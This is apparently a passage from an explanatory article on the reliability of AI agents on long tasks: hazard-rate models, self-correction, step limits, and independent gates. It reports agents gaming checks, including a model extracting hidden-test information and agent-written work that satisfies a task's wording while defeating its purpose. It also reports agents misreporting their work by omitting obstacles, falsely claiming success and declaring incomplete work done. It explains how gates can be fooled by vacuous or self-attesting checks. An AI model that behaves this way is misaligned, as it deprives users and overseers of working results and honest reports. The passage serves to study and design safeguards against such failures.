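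Even an automatic check can accept attempts that should fail. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same setup. Retrying makes a false pass more likely. If each attempt at a task the agent can't complete has a 1% chance of passing the check, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false completion.

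### A half-life for agents

A long task gives an agent more opportunities to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, provided it hasn't failed already. A minute here is a minute of the time a human expert would need. The chance of completing a task of length T is then

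S(T) = 2^(−T/H)

where H is the agent's 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of all two-day tasks.

The formula follows if a task is a chain of steps, each with the same independent chance of failure, and the agent must get every step right. Ord therefore took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from their mistakes. Ord inferred this from the shape of a curve, and nobody in the study observed agents trying to correct their mistakes.

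Under the model, the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five, should be about a third of the 50% horizon H, because solving 2^(−T/H) = 0.8 gives T = 0.32H. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

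Later language models fit a constant hazard less well. In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, as summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours for the public frontier. A constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. These estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with a constant hazard, since the 50% horizon could be as low as 5 hours, which would predict an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours. But according to Metavert, the 50% horizon was about four to ten times the 80% horizon across a list of recent models, more than the factor of 3.1 that a constant hazard requires.

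In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter κ:

S(T) = 2^(−(T/H)^κ)

The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and appears to fall as the task goes on if κ is below 1. The estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for human experts was about 0.37. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

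| Task length | Success with constant hazard | Success with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 95% |
| 1.5 hours | 92% | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% |

The second curve comes close to METR's 80% at 1.5 hours. The top row is discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on an agent, because agents fail short tasks more often than a half-life would imply. Ord warns against reading precise values for high reliability off either curve. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

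METR's newest measurements, published in November 2026, appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If the hazard is constant, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete a quarter of two-week tasks and 87% of one-day tasks.

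Estimates of single horizons are uncertain at this level. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval is wide because METR's earlier suite had few very long tasks, and people had only guessed how long many of them take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, an error that stretched every time by the same factor would not change the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, so it could not explain why that ratio differs from the constant-hazard model's prediction.

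The time a task takes a human may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for these systems, though difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. If the hazard per minute were constant, a 30-minute task would have 15 times the accumulated hazard of a 2-minute one.

### Why the curve can't show whether agents recover

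A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the falling hazard even if an agent doesn't become safer the further it gets. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have one of 10 hours, with a constant hazard in each group. Then 28% of attempts fail in the first hour, 22% of the remaining attempts fail in the second, and only 7% of those still remaining fail in the eleventh. The failure rate falls because most attempts at hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly attempts at easy ones.

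Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant, or rises within each task, so the same curve could come from agents that repair many of their mistakes or from agents that repair none. Ord had raised the possibility of such mixtures in a footnote to his first paper.

Repeated runs of the same task supply some of the missing information. If a task has a constant hazard λ, the chance that two independent runs of length t both succeed is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt), the same as the chance that one run of length 2t succeeds. This holds for every λ, so it also holds on average when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at each length. By the same argument, the length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary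 50% horizon.

METR's data do not appear to fit a constant hazard. Zhao cites fits by Merlet Echavarría (2026) in which the four-run horizon is shorter than the single-run horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, less than a constant hazard predicts. Repeated runs of the same task have more similar outcomes than a constant hazard allows, even after accounting for differences in difficulty between tasks. Zhao's own estimates show the same pattern for most of the strongest models, and suggest that difficulty on a given task grows more than proportionally with its length. This evidence is fragile. In the newer of METR's two data sets, nine of ten leading models showed the effect in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed completing.

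All of these calculations also assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on a chain of arithmetic steps, each of which multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. A 24-step task was exactly the first half of a 48-step task, so any difference in performance on the shared steps had to come from the context around them.

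With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. The largest cause of the drop in both models was the longer list of numbers in the prompt. These are small models on an artificial task, and METR's agents work very differently, but the result undermines any estimate that predicts success on a long task by multiplying the success rates of short ones.

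### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

Long tasks can also go wrong because mistakes accumulate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates this from difficulties with planning or knowledge by giving the model the plan and the knowledge it needs. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, and on every turn it looks up some words and adds their numbers to a running total.

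On such a task, a small gain in accuracy lets an agent complete many more steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error. At 0.999, it has about the same chance of completing 693.

Real models did worse than a fixed accuracy would imply. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed a chosen share of the earlier answers in the conversation history to wrong ones, then measured accuracy on a later turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total properly, even from a wrong starting value, so that an inherited error didn't count twice. Models made more new mistakes when their context contained more old ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

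Larger models showed self-conditioning too. Models that think before answering were much less prone to it and could carry out far longer tasks in a single turn. Most leading models now reason this way, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for current agents than it was for the plain chat models of 2025. Zhao's result is consistent with this. On steps 19 to 24, Qwen3-8B failed 13% of the time in the long task and 2% in the short one, counting only runs without an earlier error, so something other than self-conditioning caused those failures.

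The 4/δ theorem assumes that attempts are independent, but another attempt in the same session isn't independent if the agent's context is full of wrong answers. A fresh session is the obvious remedy. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a separate task, starting from the true value at step 24, its error rate returned to the level of an ordinary short task. The experiment can't show whether the shorter lists or the clean context caused the improvement. Zhao also supplied the true starting value, and an agent that carried over a wrong one would have continued accurately from that wrong value.

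### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) took the idea of short, fresh tasks to an extreme. The test was the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, so a single agent with an error rate of 1% per move would have no realistic chance of finishing.

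The system splits the work into single moves. For each move, it sends the model the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history, in several separate calls and counts the answers as votes. It makes a move once that move leads every other by k votes. With k = 3, it solved the whole puzzle without an error.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, all wrong votes agree (the worst case), and voting stops when one move leads by k. For any sequence of votes in which the right move wins, swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong move wins. The swapped sequence has k more wrong votes than right ones, so its probability is (q/p)ᵏ times that of the original. The odds of a wrong decision are therefore exactly (q/p)ᵏ.

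With an error rate of 1% and k = 3, the chance that the vote picks a wrong move is about one in 970,000. The system would then have a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. Raising k to 4 increases that chance to 99% and adds roughly one vote per move. A small increase in k can therefore offset a very large increase in the number of moves.

The calculation assumes that votes are independent and that, on every move, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The mixed-difficulty problem therefore also arises at the level of single steps. Suppose that on each of just ten of the million moves, the model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its average accuracy would hardly change. But with k = 3, the right answer would have only a 23% chance of winning each of those ten votes, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning them all.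 A larger k would make this worse, because it more strongly favors the answer the model gives most often.

Meyerson and colleagues saw a hint of correlated errors. A few moves needed many more votes than the others, which they acknowledge could be cause for concern. In this puzzle, errors were independent enough for the right move to win each time. The puzzle was also unusually well suited to voting, because the prompt contained everything needed to choose the next move: the rule, the current position and the previous move. Before an agent could use voting to debug a program, someone would have to divide the work into small steps whose answers can be compared. METR says its longer tasks cannot be trivially split into independent pieces.

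### Three conditions for self-correction

An agent that repairs its own work can avoid starting again. It is certain to correct an error only if it keeps checking its work for as long as the error remains, some check detects the error, and a repair is still possible at that point.

The first condition resembles a fairness assumption because it excludes runs in which the agent could always check again but never does. The second requires more than a positive average chance of detection. If each check independently catches an error with probability 0.5, only one error in 1,024 remains undetected after ten checks. But if the agent can never detect half of all errors and always catches the rest, ten checks catch no more errors than a single check. The third condition excludes traps.

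*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolated the first condition by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Models that could correct the error in the user's message often failed to correct it in their own answer. Across 14 models, the average "blind spot", which measures how much worse they did on errors in their own answers, was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models could evidently detect and repair many of the errors but hadn't started looking for them. An agent's developers can meet this condition by scheduling checks instead of relying on the model to start them.

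Detecting errors has proved harder. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer 200 school mathematics problems, then review and revise its answers without outside information. It had 191 correct answers at first, 183 after one round of review and 178 after a second. When the experimenters told the model which of its original answers were wrong and let it revise only those, the number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195.

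The comparison shows that much of the success in earlier reports of self-correction came from the outside signal. That signal triggers a new attempt when the answer is wrong and prevents the model from changing an answer that is right. With the same signal, random guessing would get a perfect score on a five-option multiple-choice test after at most five answers per question. Much of what looks like self-correction with outside feedback is therefore retrying with a reliable check.

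Tyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*, tested separately whether models could find mistakes and whether they could fix them. The models were poor at finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning, even when the error was unambiguous. Once the experimenters pointed out the step, the models often repaired the rest.

Outside feedback doesn't always make the repair easy, however, because a failed test shows that a program is wrong without identifying the fault. Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, asked GPT-4 to repair programs that had already failed their tests, so it didn't have to detect the failures itself. Its repairs passed 33% of the time when it wrote its own explanation of the fault, compared with 53% when a human programmer wrote the explanation.

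Most of these experiments used models that are now outdated, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Researchers have also trained models specifically to correct themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt competition mathematics problems twice, asking it to review its work before the second attempt. Before this training, the model changed 4.6% of all answers from wrong to right but 15.8% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training, the figures were 5.8% and 1.4%, and accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.4%.

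These figures can be put in the terms of Dijkstra's ring. Turning wrong answers into right ones is convergence, and leaving right answers alone is closure. Let r be the chance that a review repairs a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. If both stayed the same in every round, accuracy would settle at

r / (r + b)

whatever it had been at the start. Before training, r was about 0.10 and b about 0.30, which gives 24%. After training they were about 0.15 and 0.02, which gives 86%. Neither chance would really stay constant, because the problems that remain wrong are harder than average. But the formula explains why more rounds of review can help one model and harm another.

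If r and b are constant and both above 0, an answer under endless review is right infinitely often and wrong infinitely often, with probability 1. In temporal notation, the model satisfies GF correct (right infinitely often) but not FG correct (eventually right and right from then on). To get a lasting correct answer, someone has to stop the reviews while the answer is right, which requires a way to recognise when it is.

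Experiments with written answers are a poor test of whether a repair is still possible, because a model can always rewrite a paragraph. An agent with tools can delete a file, send an email or spend money. It might then pass the other two tests, by continuing to check and by noticing exactly what it did wrong, but still be unable to fix the mistake.

### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

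If an agent neither succeeds by retrying nor corrects its work, the user can still act on an honest report. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI (2026) reports that in two tests its newest models failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The new models scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

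Such an agent meets its deadline but breaks the promise to succeed or report failure. The failure is silent for anyone who reads only the final message, even if the log of tool calls records the missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. The behaviour therefore depends partly on what developers ask for, although some obstacles still go unmentioned.

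The effect on users depends on how often obstacles occur. Suppose an obstacle prevents the agent from finishing one task in ten, and the agent omits the obstacle from 20% of its reports on those tasks. Then 2.2% of the reports that mention no obstacle conceal an unfinished task. If the omission rate doubles, the number of hidden unfinished tasks also doubles, but the reports look better because fewer of them mention a problem. Nobody retries or repairs these tasks, because the user doesn't know that another attempt is needed.

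## What step limits and independent checks deliver in agent software

Developers can limit an agent's steps, which should keep a run from continuing forever, and add an independent check, which should keep unfinished work from counting as done. They then don't have to trust the agent to stop or to report failure. But both safeguards can fail unnoticed, because the limit may not apply to the loop that repeats and the check may pass bad work.

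### Loops that no limit covers

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 Python agent projects on GitHub for "infinite agentic loops", in which an agent can keep calling models or tools, or adding to its stored history, without any effective limit. Their program, which analyses source code without running it, found 340 candidate loops, and a language model then discarded all but 74. The researchers read the code for those 74 and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

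The model's output controlled whether the loop ended in 26 of the 68 failures, and a tool controlled the retries in 28. None of the 68 loops had a strong bound, but that isn't a separate finding, because a loop was counted as a failure only if it lacked one.

One of the loops is in a project called Bisheng, in code that sends requests to Moonshot's language models:

1. The program sends the conversation to the model.
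2. The reply includes a "finish reason", which indicates why the model stopped writing. The loop continues if the reason is missing or is a request for tools, and otherwise it ends.
3. If the model asked for a web search, the program adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and returns to step 1.
4. If the model asked for any other tool, the program stops reading the list of requests, but it doesn't leave the main loop. It returns to step 1 without answering the request.

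This loop ends when the model stops calling tools, which presumably happens in most runs. Proving that it always ends would require a fairness assumption about the model. That assumption is especially risky because, as Hou and colleagues point out, users and documents can influence a model's output, so an attacker could keep a loop going.

Popular agent frameworks offer limits on turns or iterations, but a limit helps only if it counts passes through the loop that keeps running. Suppose a writing agent may take at most ten turns, and an evaluator calls it again whenever the draft isn't good enough. Each call resets the count. After 100 rejected drafts the agent may have taken 1,000 turns, though its counter has never gone above ten. To prevent this, developers have to limit the number of rejections or the whole run.

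Some of the loops look like sensible error handling. When the model returns an empty reply, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries.

Hou and colleagues found loops that could run forever but did not observe any that had. Some would probably end in an error, since 19 of the 68 could fill the model's context. The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share could be higher. The researchers confirmed seven failures that their program had missed, and they looked for these only in the 264 projects where it had already found candidates. The language model's filtering also varied, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on the same candidates. Six of the 74 alerts were false because the program had failed to recognise the loop's limit,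 such as a framework's default of three iterations.

### Worker, gate and budget

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe a design that puts the limit and the decision about completion outside the agent. A worker attempts the task, a gate inspects the result, and a budget fixed in advance limits the attempts. The gate doesn't read the worker's account of what it did, and the worker may not change the gate's code or reference data. Every run ends in one of five states:

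- **DONE:** the gate passed the work.
- **HALT:** the budget ran out, or several attempts in a row made no progress.
- **PAUSE:** the run is waiting for a person's approval.
- **KILLED:** someone stopped the run, or the worker changed a protected file.
- **ERROR:** the gate could not judge the work.

Only DONE is a claim about the work. If the gate is correct and nobody has to approve anything, this design guarantees that the agent either succeeds or reports failure. Separating HALT from ERROR lets a user distinguish a failed task from a broken check.

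Agents' false claims of success are a good reason not to let them decide when they are done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with the actual state of the systems they worked on. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports that in simulated physical environments, 65–88% of false claims of success, depending on the model, came when the agent had made no progress.

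Asking another language model to read the log is a weak remedy. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that such judges treated confident wording and long sequences of actions as signs of success. Requiring evidence of completion works better. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) compared two stopping rules for agents that started from partly finished tasks. Agents stopped too early in none of 66 runs under the rule that required this evidence, compared with 40 of 66 under the other. The stricter rule had drawbacks, but on three new kinds of fault it led to about as many supported completions as the other rule, 31 of 36 compared with 30.

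Bhardwaj and colleagues happened to see a gate catch a false completion when they ran four commercial agents on the same tasks. One agent ended in HALT every time, and they found that it lacked permission to write files in the usual way. When they asked it directly to create a file, it put the file in a private folder and reported "Created and verified". The gate had checked the right folder, found nothing new and rejected the work. The HALT showed that the agent had failed but not why, and the researchers nearly published the failure as a weakness of the agent when their own configuration was at fault.

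### Repairs that renew a budget

A single loop limited to m attempts will end as long as every attempt and every check ends. Termination is harder to prove when a failure in one loop can restart another. For example, suppose a coder and a tester may each restart the other once, but a restart gives an agent a fresh budget, including its right to restart the other. The two agents can then keep restarting each other forever.

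1. The tester fails and uses its one restart on the coder.
2. The coder fails too, and uses its own restart on the tester.
3. The tester now has a full budget again, so it can restart the coder.

This can continue forever, though neither agent ever exceeds its limit.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prevent this with a single allowance of R restarts for the whole system, which nothing renews. The system makes one initial pass, and each restart begins another, so there are at most R + 1 passes. If loop v may make mᵥ attempts in each pass, the total number of attempts is at most

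(R + 1) × Σ mᵥ

For three loops with five attempts each and R = 2, the upper bound is 3 × 15 = 45 attempts. The true maximum is often lower, because a restart reruns only one loop and those that depend on it, but anyone can calculate this bound from the settings before the run starts.

The proof uses a rank, as in Floyd's method, but this rank is a pair of numbers: the restarts left and the attempts left in the current pass. Each attempt lowers the second number. Each restart lowers the first, though it may raise the second. We compare pairs by the first number and use the second only to break ties, so every attempt and every restart lowers the rank. The rank can't fall forever, so the run ends. The proof needs no fairness assumption, but it excludes runs that wait for a person.

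The single allowance works because nothing renews it. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat having only one as essential, but separate allowances would also work if restarts never renewed them, because the total number of restarts could not exceed their sum. A single allowance is simpler to check. The coder and tester above couldn't both occur in Bhardwaj and colleagues' design, which lets a loop restart only the loops it depends on. But even one loop could continue forever if it renewed its own allowance each time it restarted an earlier loop.

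The restart count must also survive a crash. The software recalculates it from a permanent log, because a count held in memory would reset to zero whenever the process restarted. When the researchers removed this safeguard to see whether a test would catch the change, the test never finished.

Time limits can have gaps too. All 69 loops in the team's catalogue declared one, but the software checked the clock only between attempts. One loop with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds. The software now stops an attempt in progress when time runs out. For every declared limit, Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend asking which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. If none would, the limit may not be enforced.

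### A loop can end without improving anything

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) gives the simplest termination proof. In its loop, one model drafts an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises. The program represents each draft's meaning as a list of numbers and can stop early when two revisions in a row barely change that list. It also has a fixed maximum number of rounds, which no setting can switch off. The round number rises by one each time, so the loop must end by that maximum, whatever the models write.

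An earlier version of the project made a stronger claim, that revision is a contraction, meaning it brings any two drafts closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating a contraction always leads towards a single final result. Shrivastava dropped this claim because nobody has shown that language models revise text this way, and because a model can give different answers to the same input. The data also count against the claim, since under a contraction each revision would change the draft less than the one before. The changes shrank on average, but they shrank every time in only about 5% of runs.

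In a test on 60 questions, ending a run once the drafts stopped changing in meaning used 38% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than running all six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. The first draft scored slightly higher on average than the sixth (0.700 against 0.670), though the difference could be due to chance. The best draft from each run averaged 0.785, but nothing the program could measure during a run identified that draft. Neither stopping rule therefore ensured that the final answer was the agent's best. The questions had short factual answers and the models were small, so revision may help more on longer tasks.

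### How gates pass bad work

A gate meant to supply the missing judgement can also be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the gates in their own catalogue and found 47 defects in code that had already passed review. In 20 cases a gate accepted bad work, and in 14 a gate still did so after a partial repair. In 2 cases a gate rejected good work, and in 11 it reported that it couldn't judge work it should have rejected.

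Many of the gates were vacuous: they passed when there was nothing to check. One task asked the worker to repair a set of accounts. The gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. Both are true of an empty file, so a worker could pass on its first attempt by deleting the accounts. The instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not enforce this.

Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched the document for citations to the law reports on its reference list and checked each one it found. An invented case in an unlisted report never matched the search, so the gate had nothing to check and passed the document. The usual repair for a vacuous gate is to require the search to find at least one item, and where possible a set minimum number.

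That repair doesn't help with a self-attesting check, where the thing being checked supplies the answer. The team found three of these in the software around the gates. For example, a test of an installer used a stand-in for Python that reported every installation as successful. The test passed even though many real systems would have refused the installation. To fix such a check, developers have to base it on something that the thing being checked can't control.

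### What a false-accept rate of 1.8% means

After the repairs, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the gates on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and the gates rejected all of them. They also accepted all 62 sound pieces. Zero errors in 209 trials doesn't mean a rate of zero. With no errors in n trials, the 95% upper limit by the method they used is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

which is 1.8% for n = 209. This figure is an upper limit, and it applies only to damage of the kinds tested. In 171 of the 209 cases, a program had emptied the file or replaced its contents with blanks or filler. AI agents had written the other 38, trying to satisfy the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. Bad work from a real agent probably looks more like those 38, and for them alone the upper limit is 9.2%.

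The bigger problem is that the team had used the same damaged examples to find and repair the defects, so success on a retest showed mainly that the team had fixed the defects those examples could expose. The team then tested the gates, without further changes, on a new kind of damage that kept a document's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 documents damaged this way (23.3%, 95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%). One gate accepted a data protection agreement that had all its headings but no text. The team had already repaired this fault in one gate but had overlooked three others with the same design.

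The 23.3% isn't a general error rate either, because the researchers designed the new damage to expose a particular weakness. Together, the two results show how much a gate's measured accuracy depends on the choice of bad examples.

All these figures come from one team, which wrote the tasks, the gates and the programs that did the damage. The paper's lead author founded the company that develops the software. The loop counts also have small discrepancies. The catalogue has 69 loops, the main test covered 57 and the test with new damage covered 54. The paper gives reasons for excluding eleven loops from the main test, which would leave 58, but in one place it subtracts twelve. Its totals for each type of gate add up to 68. These discrepancies don't change the error rates, which are shares of damaged pieces, not of loops.

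### How retries produce false completions

Suppose a gate accepts a bad piece of work with probability α, independently on each attempt. If all of an agent's m attempts are bad, the chance that the gate accepts one of them is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

If α = 0.018, an agent that can't do the task at all would still end in DONE about 30% of the time with twenty attempts (1 − 0.982²⁰) and 9% of the time with five. If α = 0.233, it would do so more than 99% of the time with twenty attempts and 73% of the time with five.

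Most agents succeed at some tasks, so the effect of a larger budget depends on the mix of tasks they can and cannot complete. Suppose again that 90% of tasks have a 0.3 chance of success per attempt and 10% have none, and that the gate accepts all good work and 1.8% of bad work.

| Attempts allowed | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Failure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 4% | 23% |
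| 20 | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| 200 | 86% | 13% | under 1% |

The agent completes many more tasks when the limit is raised from 5 to 20 attempts. Raising it from 20 to 200 adds almost no completed tasks, but nearly all the runs that would have reported failure now falsely report completion. With no limit, a run ends in DONE with probability 1, even on an impossible task, for the same reason that the retrying agent's upload almost surely succeeds.

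So a larger budget can replace an endless run with a false completion, which is harder to notice. A user can see that a run is still going or that it ended in HALT, but a false DONE looks just like a real one.

Real attempts may not be independent. A gate that applies a fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same file, so an agent gains nothing by resubmitting an unchanged file. An agent that reads each rejection and adjusts its work may do better than chance, because it can gradually learn what the gate misses. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest measuring whether α rises from one attempt to the next, but they don't yet have enough data.

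A second gate helps if work must pass both. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding one never increases the share of bad work accepted, even if the second gate is an unreliable language model, because the first gate must still accept the work. If the second gate accepts 10% of bad work and its errors are independent of the first gate's, that share, α, falls from 0.018 to 0.0018, and the chance of a false DONE in twenty bad attempts is 3.5%. The benefit is smaller if both gates miss the same flaws, which is more likely when the same model wrote both. A second gate may also reject more good work.

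### The cost of a tight limit

A strict limit on retries, meant to prevent false completions, can also cut off work that would have succeeded. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), a simulated robot that had to put several objects in place succeeded on 51.5% of tasks with a limit of 30 steps, 60.0% with 50 and 59.4% with 100. The 30-step limit often stopped the robot before it had placed everything, but raising the limit from 50 to 100 brought no further gain. *EpiBench* (2026) found the same pattern with agents that gather evidence from research papers. Raising the limit from five tool calls to ten increased their success rate, but raising it to fifteen made little or no further difference.

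Higher limits can coincide with worse results. In *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents strict limits on searches and output, and counted any run that exceeded them as a failure. On one set of questions, answers scored 0.60 out of 1 with a limit of two searches and 300 tokens, but 0.56 with a limit of three searches and 500 tokens. They suggest that the extra budget may have led to redundant searching.

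An agent that runs out of budget might still have failed with a larger one. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn a language model's skill at a task into a cheap, reusable program. A limit of 5 million tokens stopped 21 of the 60 runs. When the researchers repeated those 21 and let them continue past the limit, the number of programs that performed clearly worse than the language model fell only from 48 to 47 out of 60. In another run, a larger budget could not have helped, because the agent submitted an incomplete file and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

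Developers need to look at what a run was doing when it reached the step limit. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) separates agents that used up their turns because they couldn't identify the right button from those that ran out of steps on a task that was simply long, such as collecting invoices from several emails. A higher limit would probably help only the second group.

Test conditions can also make a limit look more generous than it is. Of the 69 loops that Bhardwaj and colleagues examined, 65 allowed ten attempts but only 60 seconds in total. Real agents took a median of 48 seconds per attempt, so enforcing the time limit would have left time for about one attempt. Nobody had noticed, because the demonstration worker needed only about 0.4 seconds per attempt and the software didn't enforce the time limit during attempts. The team now allows 90 seconds per attempt, just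 above the 75th percentile of the measured times. It did not base the allowance on the slowest attempt, which took 271 seconds, because the time limit would then hardly ever take effect before the limit on attempts.

A hard limit can also prevent the agent from reporting a failure. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, 69 attempts reached a budget limit before the agent had stated whether it had succeeded. The surrounding software can report that the budget ran out, but it may lack information about what the agent had finished or what had gone wrong.

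Bhardwaj and colleagues deal with this by reserving the last part of the time limit for a handover note. With a limit of 600 seconds and a reserve of 60, the agent works for at most 540 seconds and then records what it did. The total stays at 600, so the note doesn't weaken the limit. Without such a record, the next run has to start from the same point with the same budget, and a task that needs more time than one run allows will never be finished, no matter how many times the developers run it.
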